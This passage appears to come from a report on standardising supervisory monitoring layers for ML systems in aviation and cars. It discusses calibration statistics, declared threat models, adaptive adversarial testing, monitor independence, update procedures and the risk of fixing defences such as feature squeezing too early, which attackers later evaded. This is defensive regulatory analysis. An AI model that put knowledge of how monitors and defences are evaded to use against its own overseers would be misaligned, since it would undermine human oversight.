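Definitions have to come first because engineers from different fields use the same words differently. TR 5469 gives the example of "validation", which in machine learning can mean a check on whether training has gone on long enough, but in safety engineering means a check on the finished product. For cars, ISO takes its AI terms from a general standard unless they conflict with safety terms. A standard for supervisory layers could use the same rule.

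Agreed terms also need precise limits. Two engineers could disagree about whether a hazy morning counts as the clear daylight that the runway detector requires, but both could check whether visibility is at least 5 kilometres, provided the system has visibility data.

The message format is probably the easiest part to standardise, since software can check whether each message has a time stamp, a model version and a health report. A standard format would also let a manufacturer replace one supplier's fog monitor with another's without rewriting the decision software.

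For calibration, a standard can require a monitor to meet a limit with a stated level of confidence. Suppose it may flag at most 5% of normal images. A monitor with a true rate just above 5% would flag about 50 of 1,000 normal test images on average, and would flag 38 or fewer less than 5% of the time. A monitor that flags 38 or fewer therefore meets the limit with 95% confidence.

The 1,000 images have to come from separate situations. An aircraft that lands ten times a day and provides one image per landing would take 100 days to collect them. An airline with 50 such aircraft could pool their images and finish in two days, but only if the cameras and routes are similar enough. A standard therefore has to define which systems may share a calibration set, or small operators will struggle to recalibrate after every change.

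System-level limits can be based on how much harm an application can tolerate. To extend the example from Hawkins, suppose a car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss at most one sign in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit, testers would need to drive it past about 6,000 signs without a miss, a distance of about 30,000 miles. No current document states, for example, whether the residual hazard and availability cost measured in the runway experiment are acceptable.

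Agreed metrics may soon have commercial value as well. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 would allow an AI system's assurance level to be lowered by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. To use this rule, a manufacturer would have to show the whole system's effect on safety, not just the detection rate of its monitors.

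A fallback test should begin at the latest moment the layer may switch, because an earlier start gives the fallback more time than it might have in service. If 299 tests all succeed, testers can say with 95% confidence that the fallback works in at least 99% of such cases. UN Regulation 157 already sets measurable limits of this kind for cars, such as a minimum wait of 10 seconds for the driver.

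Alarm limits from the process industries are a starting point for limiting operator workload, but they don't measure whether operators make good decisions about the alarms they receive. EASA points out that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A standard can require a trial with trained operators, realistic cases and a minimum accuracy. That minimum would have to be based on research on each task, because results from volunteers who classify photographs may not apply to pilots.

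### Requirements that are only partly measurable

A declared threat model lists what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. For a runway detector, the list might include knowing the model's weights and placing a printed patch of up to 10 square metres near the runway, but exclude touching the aircraft. An assessor can check that the developer wrote down these assumptions and tested against them, but nobody can measure whether the list is complete. A manufacturer also has an incentive to assume a weak attacker. A standard could limit this by setting minimum assumptions, such as an attacker who knows how every monitor works.

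Attack tests have a similar limit. Testers can exactly repeat a test on a fixed set of blurred or foggy images, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. A standard can specify the attackers' knowledge, time and independence. A pass then means that one team failed to defeat the layer in the time allowed, such as 30 days, which is useful evidence but not a measured failure rate. The certificate should state the date and the threat model so that buyers know what the result covers.

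The authority that reviews these tests needs its own experts. EASA includes expertise, documentation, audit access and test evidence in what authorities should consider before they oversee AI. Few authorities are likely to employ specialists in adversarial attacks for every industry, so they may have to share test laboratories. The developer should not choose its own laboratory without controls, because a poor defence looks strong when the team attacking it is unskilled.

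An assessor can check a monitor's independence by inspecting whether it has its own sensor, computer and training data. Testers can also count how often it misses the model's errors. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of these errors, they need at least 29 errors if it catches them all, or 46 if it misses one. A good model makes few errors on ordinary inputs, so collecting enough errors may take a long time.

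This test measures only errors that resemble the ones collected. TR 5469 recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to reduce shared mistakes, but it does not settle whether existing measures of diversity can identify the most reliable combination. An attack may also make two monitors fail together even if they looked independent in every ordinary test.

An expiry date for a calibration is hard to choose because a camera may work unchanged for years or get a scratch on its lens the day after calibration. A fixed date is easy to enforce but has little connection to the risk. Calibration could instead lapse after specific events, such as a new camera or a confirmed drift alarm, with a maximum period as a precaution. The system could still run on an outdated calibration after a change too small or too sudden for the drift test to detect in time.

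Rules for updates can state clearly when a review is necessary. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's existing guidance, any change to the hardware or software a model runs on requires an analysis of which safety objectives engineers must reassess. Scholz and colleagues likewise conclude that updates to models or system settings must trigger a review of the safety assumptions. Deciding how much to retest is harder because a changed weight in a neural network can affect its output for any input. Engineers therefore cannot limit the tests to one function, as they often can with conventional software.

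Requiring full reapproval for every update would delay security fixes. An authority could instead approve an update procedure in advance, with fixed tests that each new version must pass and limits it must meet. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for some changes to medical devices. For a supervisory layer, the procedure would have to include new adaptive attacks on each version. Urgent fixes could be deployed earlier under tighter operating limits, for instance only in good visibility.

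### One general standard or several

The same energy score or drift test can monitor a car, a drone or a factory robot, so a single standard would let suppliers calibrate and document it once in the same format. Scholz and colleagues report that car engineers currently have to combine three standards with little guidance on how they fit together. They warn of duplicated documents, inconsistent practices and longer testing. They propose one development process for all three, and illustrate it with a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages.

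But this example also suggests that the applications differ widely. A motor controller takes a few electrical measurements as input, while a runway detector takes an image with millions of pixel values. A car can stop within seconds, but an aircraft has to climb away. A language model has no clear equivalent of a landing cone, and its operator may be more worried about harmful text than about wrong answers. A single limit for residual hazard, or a single list of permitted fallbacks, would be too strict for some of these systems and too weak for others.

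As a compromise, a standard for supervisory layers could follow existing rules and combine a general part with additions for each industry. ISO explains that PAS 8800 adapts the general framework of TR 5469 to road vehicles. In aviation, EASA has divided its rulemaking into a general framework, generic guidance on how to comply, and adaptations for particular areas. For supervisory layers, the general part would contain the definitions, message format, calibration method and rules for reporting tests. Each industry would add its own threat models, safety limits, fallbacks and operator trials.

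Some disagreements would remain under this division. A company that sells the same camera system for cars and aircraft might still have to meet two sets of limits, but it could use the same measurements for both.

### The risk of fixing methods too early

A standard can keep a weak method in use. In 2018, researchers reported how to evade feature squeezing, a defence published the year before. If authorities had required feature squeezing when it was published, manufacturers would have had to keep it to remain compliant, even if they knew of something better.

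TR 5469 contains a mild version of this problem. It recommends testing image-transforming defences with a particular attack, expectation over transformation, which searches for changes that still work after many random alterations. This was sensible when simpler attacks gave misleading results. Making it a fixed requirement would encourage developers to defend against that attack and neglect others. Standards also take years to change. ISO's catalogue page marks PAS 8800 for revision, less than two years after publication.

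Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States differ on how early to write general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards-first", with common objectives in place before it approves the first applications. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with individual applications and plans to standardise later.

One of its first cases was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. It then agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules. The developers chose a low-risk function, at level D, because the pilot makes the final decision.

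Starting with real products reduces the chance of writing rules for problems that engineers do not have. But engineers can learn little from a tool that gives advice during cruise about a fallback that has only seconds to work near the ground, or about attackers who can choose where to place an adversarial patch. If each project also negotiates its own evidence requirements, the results may be hard to compare. Waiting for more experience also has a drawback, because companies will meanwhile deploy supervisory layers and test them in ways that suit their own products.

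It seems best to standardize measurements before methods. A standard could require every developer to report residual hazard, loss of availability, detection delay and the results of adaptive attacks for the complete layer, but let developers choose their own detectors. An annex, reviewed every year by a committee, could list recommended methods. Limits on these measures could apply first to functions whose failure causes little harm, and become stricter as test results accumulate.
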